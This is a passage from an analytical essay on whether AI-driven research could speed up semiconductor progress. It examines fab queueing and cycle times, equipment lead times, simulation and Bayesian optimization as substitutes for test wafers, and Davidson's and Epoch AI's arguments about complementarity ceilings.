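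Managers can shorten the wait for a few lots without buying machines. In *A Study on the Impact of Lot Priorities on Cycle Times*, Wartelle, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues (2023) simulated a group of 20 machines at a STMicroelectronics fab in France, using records of about 17,500 lots from two weeks in 2020. They labeled a random fraction of the lots "hot" and moved those to the front of each queue. When fewer than 10 percent of the lots were hot, the hot lots moved more than three times as fast as they would have without priorities, and ordinary lots slowed by less than 10 percent. The advantage shrinks as more lots get priority and disappears when all of them have it. Some fabs keep a machine idle until a "super hot" lot arrives, which eliminates the queue but wastes machine time.

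The simulation covers one area of one fab, so it doesn't show that a complete pass would be three times as fast, but it can inform a rough calculation for the twelve-cycle project. Suppose each wafer spends 80 days in the fab, 20 being processed and 60 waiting. If priority cuts the waiting to 20 days, the physical part of each cycle takes 50 days instead of 90. With no waiting, it takes 30.

| Treatment of the wafers | Twelve cycles, instantaneous thinking | Six cycles, instantaneous thinking |
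|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lots | 1,080 days (1.7 times as fast) | 540 days (3.3 times) |
| Priority lots | 600 days (3 times) | 300 days (6 times) |
| No waiting | 360 days (5 times) | 180 days (10 times) |

All the speedups are relative to the original 1,800 days. The gains from faster handling and better planning multiply, and together they raise the limit far more than faster thinking alone does. But development lots often have priority already, and if so, the company already has part of this gain.

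SEMI's *Maximize Your Manufacturing Efficiency recording* presents an analysis by the consultancy FabTime, which names utilization, variability and the number of machines qualified for a step as the main causes of long fab times. Some machines also stand idle because no operator is free. Fabs can improve all of this without new physics, and AI could help managers schedule machines and predict breakdowns.

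Processing time is harder to cut, but it isn't fixed either. A scanner may need a minute to print one wafer, but the lot can't leave until all 25 are done, which can take 45 minutes. Rapidus therefore wants every machine to process wafers one at a time. According to van Gerven, the company claims that this shortens a 2-nanometer pass from 120 days to 50, and to 15 for hot lots. If raw processing makes up a fifth to a third of the usual 120 days, it takes 24 to 40 days, so a 15-day pass would require faster processing as well as empty queues. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* reports that some machines handle fewer wafers this way and that the equipment is more complex and expensive.

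Rapidus also offers a first indication of how much fast wafers help by themselves. It had working test transistors in July 2025 and was supposed to demonstrate working SRAM cells by the summer of 2026. According to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarizes, it missed that milestone and was also struggling with contamination in its fab. A year is long enough for seven passes of 50 days or 24 passes of 15 days. The company may not have reached those speeds, and it is new to manufacturing, so this isn't a clean test. Still, short cycles are of little use if engineers can't tell from each result what went wrong. Better analysis would help them do so, which makes cognitive labor more valuable in a fast fab than in a slow one.

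### From a working process to a stock of chips

A finished technology adds nothing to the supply of AI labor until fabs have installed it and made many chips with it. The wait depends on what has changed. For a new chip design on an existing process, it is mainly the time the first wafers spend in the fab, which is up to about four months. For a new process, companies typically begin risk production, a trial phase before the process is fully proven, about a year before volume production, according to Tom's Hardware. Ishimaru, of Rapidus, says a specialized chip takes about three years to go from concept to first shipments.

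New equipment takes longer still, and delivery times have grown during the AI boom, for research fabs as well. CNews' *Заказанного три года ждут* (2026), a Russian report based on Korean and Taiwanese sources, puts the wait for machines from the five largest toolmakers at up to 12 months in July 2026, up from about six, and the wait for deposition machine parts at up to 10 months, up from four. Wang's *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months* (2026) reported that by September toolmakers were waiting that long for some critical parts.

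Such waits come mostly from queues, but a chip company can't remove them by managing its own fab better. CNews reports that customers offer to pay extra for faster delivery, but the Japanese suppliers with the longest waits have no spare capacity and hesitate to expand because they fear that demand will collapse. ASML is adding capacity, but its chief executive acknowledged in October 2026 that supply would fall short in 2027 and 2028 (Khaleej Times, *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, 2026). The first phase of its expansion in Eindhoven won't open until 2029. Some customers already want to place orders for 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

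Even with the machines in place, output grows gradually. Rapidus plans to start at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 within its first year of production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets 2nm mass production in 2027*. The new chips then take time to accumulate. Suppose fabs make half as many AI chips each year as are already installed, and no old ones are retired. If the new chips are twice as good, total computing power doubles after a year of production. If they are ten times as good, it doubles after about ten weeks. Large improvements therefore shorten the time it takes to build a useful stock, but they don't shorten the months that the first wafers spend in the fab.

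These lags slow the feedback loop even if AI develops new technology instantly. If each cycle takes 18 months and makes chips twice as good, chip quality doubles every 18 months. It can double faster only if the cycles get shorter or each one brings a larger improvement. The earlier growth equations leave out this delay.

Forethought expects the lags to shrink as AI automates the fastest parts of the loop first and the resulting progress helps shorten the slower ones. As a theoretical limit, it considers a world in which fabs make chips in a day and chip technology doubles about that fast, citing fruit flies, whose numbers (and brains) can double in days. Better scheduling can't bring today's fabs near that speed. At 5 to 16 hours of processing per layer, a chip with 80 layers needs 17 to 53 days even without any waiting. Making chips in a day would require a different manufacturing method,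 which engineers would have to develop through learning cycles in today's fabs.

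## How AI could replace, choose or multiply experiments

The ceiling on research input applies when the supply of experiments and the methods of learning from them are fixed. AI could change both by simulating what engineers now test on wafers, choosing more informative tests, or helping companies run more tests. Each change affects a different part of the formula. The table shows how each would affect the ceiling of 9.9 from the main example (s = 0.6, ρ = −0.4). Its figures and this section's other worked examples are original calculations.

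| Change | Effect on the formula | New ceiling | When the ceiling disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation answers half the questions that used to need wafers | The weight on experiments falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and each remaining question gets twice as many wafers | 112 | If σ rises to one or above |
| Each experiment reveals six times as much | 6E replaces E | 59 | If the gain keeps growing with cognitive labor |
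| Companies run twice as many experiments | 2E replaces E | 20 | Never, but it keeps rising as long as E grows |

### Simulation in place of wafers

Device simulation starts from a drawing of a transistor. The software divides the drawing into small cells and solves equations for the voltage and the flow of charge in each one. The result is a curve of current against gate voltage, which engineers would otherwise measure on a wafer. The equations contain numbers that depend on the material and how it was made, such as how easily electrons move and how many get trapped at a surface. Engineers calibrate these numbers by adjusting them until the simulated curve matches a measured one.

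Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic TCAD Calibration Workflow for Oxide Semiconductor Transistors*, used an AI agent for this job. (TCAD, technology computer-aided design, is the industry's name for such simulation.) Their transistor had a channel of indium oxide with 2 percent tungsten. A commercial simulator solved the equations. The agent compared the simulated and measured curves, varied one parameter at a time to see which corrected the largest mismatch, and proposed an adjustment within set limits. If a mismatch remained, it searched the simulator's manual and the research literature for a physical effect missing from the model, and a person reviewed the addition. The agent kept a change only if it lowered a combined error score, and five changes cut that score from 2.59 to 0.18.

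The calibrated model also worked in conditions the agent hadn't fitted it to. At other voltages and with a channel twice as long, it predicted the voltage at which the transistor switches on to within 46 millivolts, and the maximum current to within about 15 percent. Engineers could therefore use it to skip some measurements. But for a channel with 4 percent tungsten, the team measured another transistor and fitted the model again. The parameter for background electron density changed 40-fold and the one for charge at the gate surface changed sign, so the old calibration would have predicted the new material's behavior poorly.

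Jeong and colleagues explain that several combinations of physical effects and parameter values can reproduce the same curve, a problem that more computing wouldn't have solved. They describe their fitted values as effective settings for the simulator, not measurements of real defects. A model can match one transistor for the wrong reasons, and engineers may not find out until they change the composition. To rule out the wrong explanations, they need another kind of measurement or another wafer. *Ga2O3 TCAD Mobility Parameter Calibration using Simulation Augmented Machine Learning* (2025) automates a similar fit for gallium oxide with a neural network trained on simulated data. Both methods save cognitive labor, but the simulation still has to match measurements of a transistor made on a wafer.

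Process simulation computes what a manufacturing step does to the wafer, for example how far added atoms spread during heating or what shape a plasma carves. An etch recipe sets, among other things, how often the plasma pulses, how long each pulse lasts and how warm the wafer is. According to Gu and colleagues, process variability can leave trenches with bowed walls, unwanted polymer deposits or an unfinished etch. To predict such faults, a simulator must calculate which particles reach each part of the surface and how they react there. Engineers tune the reaction rates until the simulated shapes match microscope images of real ones, and they usually need new rates for a new gas or material.

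Lithography simulation computes how light passes through the mask and lenses into a light-sensitive layer, the resist, and which parts of the resist then dissolve. The optics follow well-known equations, but the chemistry of the resist is less certain, so engineers print test patterns and measure the widths of the lines. Some faults are also random, because extreme ultraviolet light delivers so few photons to each tiny feature that identical features can print differently. A simulator can estimate how often a line will break, but if the acceptable rate is one break in many billions of features, small errors in the model matter and engineers have to check the rate on wafers.

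All three kinds of simulation include only the mechanisms that someone has put into them. If Intel's engineers had simulated their new insulator as a perfectly smooth film, they could not have discovered the pockets that trapped charge. Simulations can miss the effects of contamination and worn machine parts in later development for the same reason.

In the formula, a simulator that answers some questions completely takes them out of the experimental part. Suppose it answers a fraction m of them, measured by spending, and engineers move the freed wafers to the rest. If those remaining questions complement one another to the same degree as thinking and experiments do, the ceiling is multiplied by

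(1−m)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

At ρ = −0.4, a simulator that answers half the questions raises the ceiling about 11-fold, from 9.9 to 112. One that answers a tenth raises it only 1.4-fold. If calibration takes a fifth of the remaining wafers, the ceiling of 112 falls to 89. The large gains come from replacing most experiments, including the full-process tests that reveal unexpected faults. A simulator that handles only the easier questions raises the ceiling less.

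Simulation could also raise σ if it keeps improving as AI systems spend more thought and computing on it, because additional thinking would then continue to replace wafers. The tungsten example suggests that this would be difficult to extend to new materials. Better calibration makes the simulation useful over a wider range of designs within one material, but each new material requires new data, and finding new materials is one of the main tasks of chip research.

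### Choosing more informative experiments

Engineers had statistical methods for choosing experiments long before modern AI. In a designed experiment, they vary several settings together across a planned set of runs, in a pattern that lets them separate each setting's effect afterward. This works well for a few settings, but trying every combination of three values for each of 11 settings would take 177,147 runs. The usual shortcuts fix the whole plan in advance, so early results can't guide later runs. Leeftink and colleagues cite earlier studies of laser dicing (cutting wafers into chips with a laser) that used designed experiments with only three to six settings.

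Their own method, Bayesian optimization, uses a statistical model to predict the result of every possible combination of settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. Predictions are fairly certain near combinations already tried and uncertain elsewhere. To select the next cut, the algorithm randomly draws one possible set of results for all combinations, consistent with the data so far, and picks the settings with the best result in that set. Settings with uncertain predictions sometimes come out best in these draws, so the algorithm explores them too. A second model predicts cracks and other faults, and the algorithm rejects settings that seem likely to cause them. For production wafers, the algorithm chose three cuts at a time. A technician ran and measured them, and the algorithm updated both models before choosing the next three.

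A self-driving laboratory also automates the physical part of the loop. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds two steps to the cycle: software translates each choice into instructions for the equipment, which then carries them out automatically.

The dicing trial saved expert labor but no wafers. On production wafers, it took about three weeks, 174 trial cuts and four wafers, while an engineer working by hand typically needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers. The best process that the algorithm found alone ran 8 percent faster than the expert's, and the 34 percent gain came only after an engineer refined it. The team also used the final model to choose an especially fast process without running further experiments. When they tested it, the process was fast, but 16 percent of the chips had cracked corners, more than the requirements allowed. The model had predicted wrongly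 for settings it had little data on.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on batteries, catalysts, solar cells and other materials, found larger reductions in the number of experiments. To reach the same target, the reference method needed a median of 6 times as many experiments as the algorithm, with results ranging from 1.3 to 100 times as many.

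Most of those comparisons measured the algorithms against random sampling, which isn't how engineers search. If a fraction p of recipes meets the target, a random search needs about 0.69/p tries for a 50 percent chance of finding one. That would be about 23,000 tries in the etch contest by Kanarik and colleagues, where about 0.003 percent of recipes worked. The algorithms had a smaller advantage over people. In one simple case with a single setting, people needed 13 or 14 trials, compared with 10 for the algorithm. In another study covered by the review, 50 expert chemists got better results than the algorithm in the first five experiments, but the algorithm was doing better on average by the fifteenth.

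Prior knowledge can help at least as much as the algorithm. In one comparison of 3D-printed structures, Adesiji and colleagues report that the same type of algorithm needed a tenth as many experiments when it started from a computer simulation of the structures. A chip company could benefit in the same way from a roughly correct simulator, even one too inaccurate to replace the tests.

Better choices of experiments can be represented by replacing E in the formula with q·E, where q is the amount engineers learn from an experiment as a multiple of today's amount. The ceiling then becomes (1−s)^(1/ρ)·q·E. If better methods raise q to 6 and it stays there, the ceiling rises from 9.9 to 59, but more thinking would still only bring research input closer to that ceiling.

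The limit disappears if q keeps growing with cognitive labor. Suppose q = C^g, where g is a constant between 0 and 1. With ρ below zero, research input eventually grows in proportion to C^g, so the responsiveness η falls to g instead of zero. The chip feedback loop can then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of wafers if g·r is greater than 1. With r = 5, g must be above 0.2, which means that every 32-fold increase in cognitive labor would have to more than double what engineers learn from each wafer, indefinitely.

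No published result measures g for chip research. Adesiji and colleagues found that the algorithms' advantage over random sampling typically peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per setting and then declined. The advantage declined because even a random search finds good settings given enough experiments, so the decline isn't evidence for a limit. To measure g, someone would have to vary the amount of thinking behind each experiment.

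Random variation is one reason to expect q to stop growing. Suppose two recipes differ in their average result by as much as individual wafers typically vary. To detect the difference reliably, engineers need about 16 wafers of each. If the difference is half as large, they need about 64. A smarter planner can trace some of the variation to causes such as the temperature of one machine, and can avoid comparisons that don't matter, but the remaining variation still limits how much it can learn from each measurement.

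A forecaster must also avoid counting the gain from better-chosen experiments twice. Any σ above zero already means that thinking can replace some experiments, and choosing experiments well is one way to do this. If an estimate of σ comes from companies that already used methods for choosing experiments, a separate rise in q should include only the gain from better methods.

### Running more experiments

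Engineers can sometimes fit many experiments on one wafer. The dicing team made about 44 trial cuts per wafer, because each cut uses only a few of the lines between chips. A lithography machine exposes a wafer one small area at a time, so engineers can give each area a different dose of light. But an etch chamber treats the whole wafer at once, so engineers normally test one recipe per wafer unless they cut the wafer up first.

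More variants per wafer also require more measurements. In the first stage of the dicing trial, when the team relied on optical measurements, two wafers were enough for 117 cuts. In the second stage, the team also broke ten chips from each side to measure their strength, and two wafers allowed only 57 cuts. If measurement is the scarcest resource, doubling the variants on a wafer may add few useful results.

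AI could also help companies use their research tools more fully, but a tool that is busy 80 percent of the time can run at most 25 percent more experiments, and queues lengthen long before it reaches that limit. Under the simple queueing formula from the previous section, raising utilization from 80 to 95 percent allows 19 percent more experiments but makes each one wait almost five times as long. Automated loading and measurement would help most in laboratories where machines sit idle at night or until a technician is available. They would help less in large fabs, many of which already run around the clock and move wafers automatically.

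A larger increase in E requires more research fabs and pilot lines, which are small production lines for developing a process. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that some technologies may not speed up until robots can rapidly expand the physical infrastructure for experiments. It estimates that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI labor, the stock of robots and other physical capital might double in about a year. This estimate is based partly on American manufacturing in 2022, which produced about $2.6 of goods for every $5.4 of physical capital. At that rate, manufacturers could replace their capital in about two years if they made nothing else, and better management by AI might shorten those two years by a factor of two to four.

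If research fabs grew that fast, the ceiling of 9.9 would reach 79 after three years. But the estimate covers manufacturing as a whole, and a car factory can't switch to making etch tools or mirrors for extreme ultraviolet light. Toolmakers wait a long time for parts, so chip equipment would probably grow more slowly than the average, at least at first.

Forethought also thinks AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots take over the work. It bases this on the gap between average and excellent workers and firms, and on office workers moving into manual jobs. Chip research would probably gain less. Only a few companies work on the most advanced processes, so there are fewer weaker firms to improve, and extra workers don't help much when everyone is waiting for the same machine.

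### Davidson's objections, applied to chips

In a research note for Forethought, Davidson gives seven objections to the claim that scarce computing power will cap progress in AI software, ordered roughly from least to most important. The objections he considers most important are much weaker when applied to chips.

Three of them concern the evidence. Estimates of σ rely on messy data, cover only small changes in the ratio of inputs, and tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson concludes that values of ρ just below zero should be taken as seriously as the lower published ones. The problems with data and extrapolation apply at least as much to chips, where nobody has estimated σ. But these problems make σ more uncertain, and its true value could be lower as well as higher.

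The long-run estimates are higher, which fits Chad Jones's hypothesis that production methods adapt to a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks AI research could adapt in days or weeks, but chip companies can't rebuild their test methods that quickly. They have also had decades to adapt to expensive wafers, using simulators, test capacitors and short runs, so they may have already found the easiest savings. But they have never had a reason to design a laboratory around cognitive labor that costs almost nothing.

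Davidson also objects that economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. If that is right, a ρ of −0.4 is too low for AI research, because with equal weights it allows a speedup of only 5.7 even with unlimited labor. Smarter workers would help chip research too, since a better engineer wastes fewer wafers, but faster thinking helps less when a wafer spends months in the fab. Eight guesses are also weak evidence, and they concern AI research, where many experiments finish much sooner.

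Davidson argues that the scarce input in AI research is the number of experiments, which can grow even if computing power doesn't. When AI algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Of the objections, this one fails most clearly for chips. Better algorithms and chips speed up simulations, but they don't make test wafers cheaper, because each wafer needs as much silicon, gas and tool time as before, and wafers for newer processes typically need more.

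Davidson argues that researchers can learn from experiments smaller than the leading models, against the objection that only those near that size count. He adds that the world's supply of near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past ten years without slowing progress. Chip engineers also learn from small experiments, but they still need full-process tests. The history of chips is less reassuring too, because progress continued while total research effort grew about 18-fold, and nobody knows how it would have gone with a shrinking supply of full-process wafers.

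He also estimates ρ from the ceiling on the speed-up. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up AI software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirtyfold. These researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, design better ones and optimize every part of the software. He therefore considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely.

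With s = 0.6, a ρ of −0.2 gives chip research a ceiling of 98. At that speed, companies would complete ten years of today's research in 37 days, but a single pass through a 2-nanometer process typically takes about 120 days. Chip researchers could reach that speed only if they almost never had to wait for the result of a full pass. A ceiling of 9.9 is easier to imagine, because it would fit ten years of research into one year, which leaves time for three full passes in a row. This check mixes the number of experiments with their duration, and the formula leaves out duration, but Davidson's own method is to ask whether the implied speed is believable. A speedup of 98 is not believable for manufacturing processes, though it might be for chip design, where most of the work needs no wafer.

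Davidson's last objection is that the CES function treats research as a chain in which the weakest link sets the pace. AI developers may have several routes to better AI, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Similarly, if process engineers are waiting for wafers, other engineers at a chip company can still improve the architecture, the layout or how they combine several chips in one package. This could keep performance per dollar rising for some time. A manufacturing process does depend on its weakest link, however, because one bad step out of hundreds can ruin the chip.

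He also mentions an extreme case: unlimited AI systems could do the arithmetic of an AI experiment by thinking it through, so thinking could in principle replace computing power completely. This works because an AI experiment is itself a computation. A test wafer is a physical object, and even with a perfect physical theory, someone would have to measure its impurities and surface flaws to predict how it behaves.

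A commenter on Forethought's note argues that the history of AI research is evidence against a low σ. The computing power available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human research labor by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labor should by now be such a severe bottleneck that more computing power would be almost worthless, yet AI companies keep buying it. Davidson agrees that this is evidence against the simple version of the model, though weaker evidence against a version that counts near-frontier experiments. Chip research hasn't been through such a lopsided change, so we can't use its history to rule out a low σ in the same way.

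Even for software, Davidson gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite these bottlenecks, effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without additional hardware.

### The case for an early limit

Epoch AI takes the opposing view in a post that Forethought quotes, arguing that complementarity is common elsewhere in the economy, so forecasters should expect some in AI research too. If σ were 0.7, as estimated for American factories, an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency rose tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledges that it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research itself.

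Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, try to derive complementarity from physics. Producing anything requires a physical action, which uses energy, and instructions for that action, which are information. They call whatever performs the action hardware, including machines, computers and human muscles. They call the source of the instructions software, including human thought as well as computer programs. A machine can replace muscles and a program can replace thought, but instructions can't replace the action. Their function for new ideas has the same form:

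dA/dt = Φ(X, S)

A is the stock of technological knowledge, X is hardware and S is software. They assume that σ between X and S is below one. With constant returns to scale, output then approaches a finite limit if software grows while hardware stays fixed, as F does in the CES formula. Growiec keeps this assumption in the slides for a later talk, *Hardware, Software, and the Future* (2025).

The physical argument shows that research is impossible without hardware, but that isn't enough to support the assumption, because it is also true under a Cobb-Douglas production function, which puts no ceiling on output. Growiec and colleagues themselves call the degree of complementarity an open question. They expect a little substitution, because people can sometimes get the same result with more resources and worse instructions, or the reverse.

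Their categories also differ from the ones used here for chips. They count computers as hardware, along with etch tools, so a simulator that replaces a test wafer replaces one kind of hardware with another, which their basic model allows freely. The framework therefore supports the claim that research is limited when the stock of every kind of machine is fixed, but it doesn't show that test wafers in particular will set that limit.

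Growiec's patent study with McAdam and Mućk provides more direct evidence. They argue that research productivity has fallen because the equipment needed to find ideas has become scarce, rather than because ideas have become harder to find, as is usually claimed, and that the productivity of research labor has risen by roughly 1 percent a year. If the same is true of chips, experiments are already holding back research, and a large supply of AI labor would make the equipment shortage worse. The study covers the whole economy, so it can't show whether chip research fits the pattern.

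Another commenter on Forethought's note suggests that the limit might arise because researchers learn from earlier results which experiments are worth running, and this knowledge goes out of date as a field advances. AI systems could absorb what today's engineers know from documents and interviews, but the next generation of processes would require new experience. Davidson replies that AI systems can pool the results of every experiment, whereas a human expert sees only a few. In chip research, that advantage would depend on companies sharing their data. Rivals such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung keep their process results secret, so each company's AI would learn mainly from its own wafers.

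Progress could still be fast even if the gains from thinking reach a limit early. Growiec and colleagues expect economic growth to accelerate roughly tenfold, even though hardware and software are complements in their model. Once AI does the thinking, growth depends on how quickly the economy adds hardware, especially computers, and they think output could eventually double every two or three years. For chip research to keep up, companies would have to expand their stock of research tools about as fast as their stock of computers.
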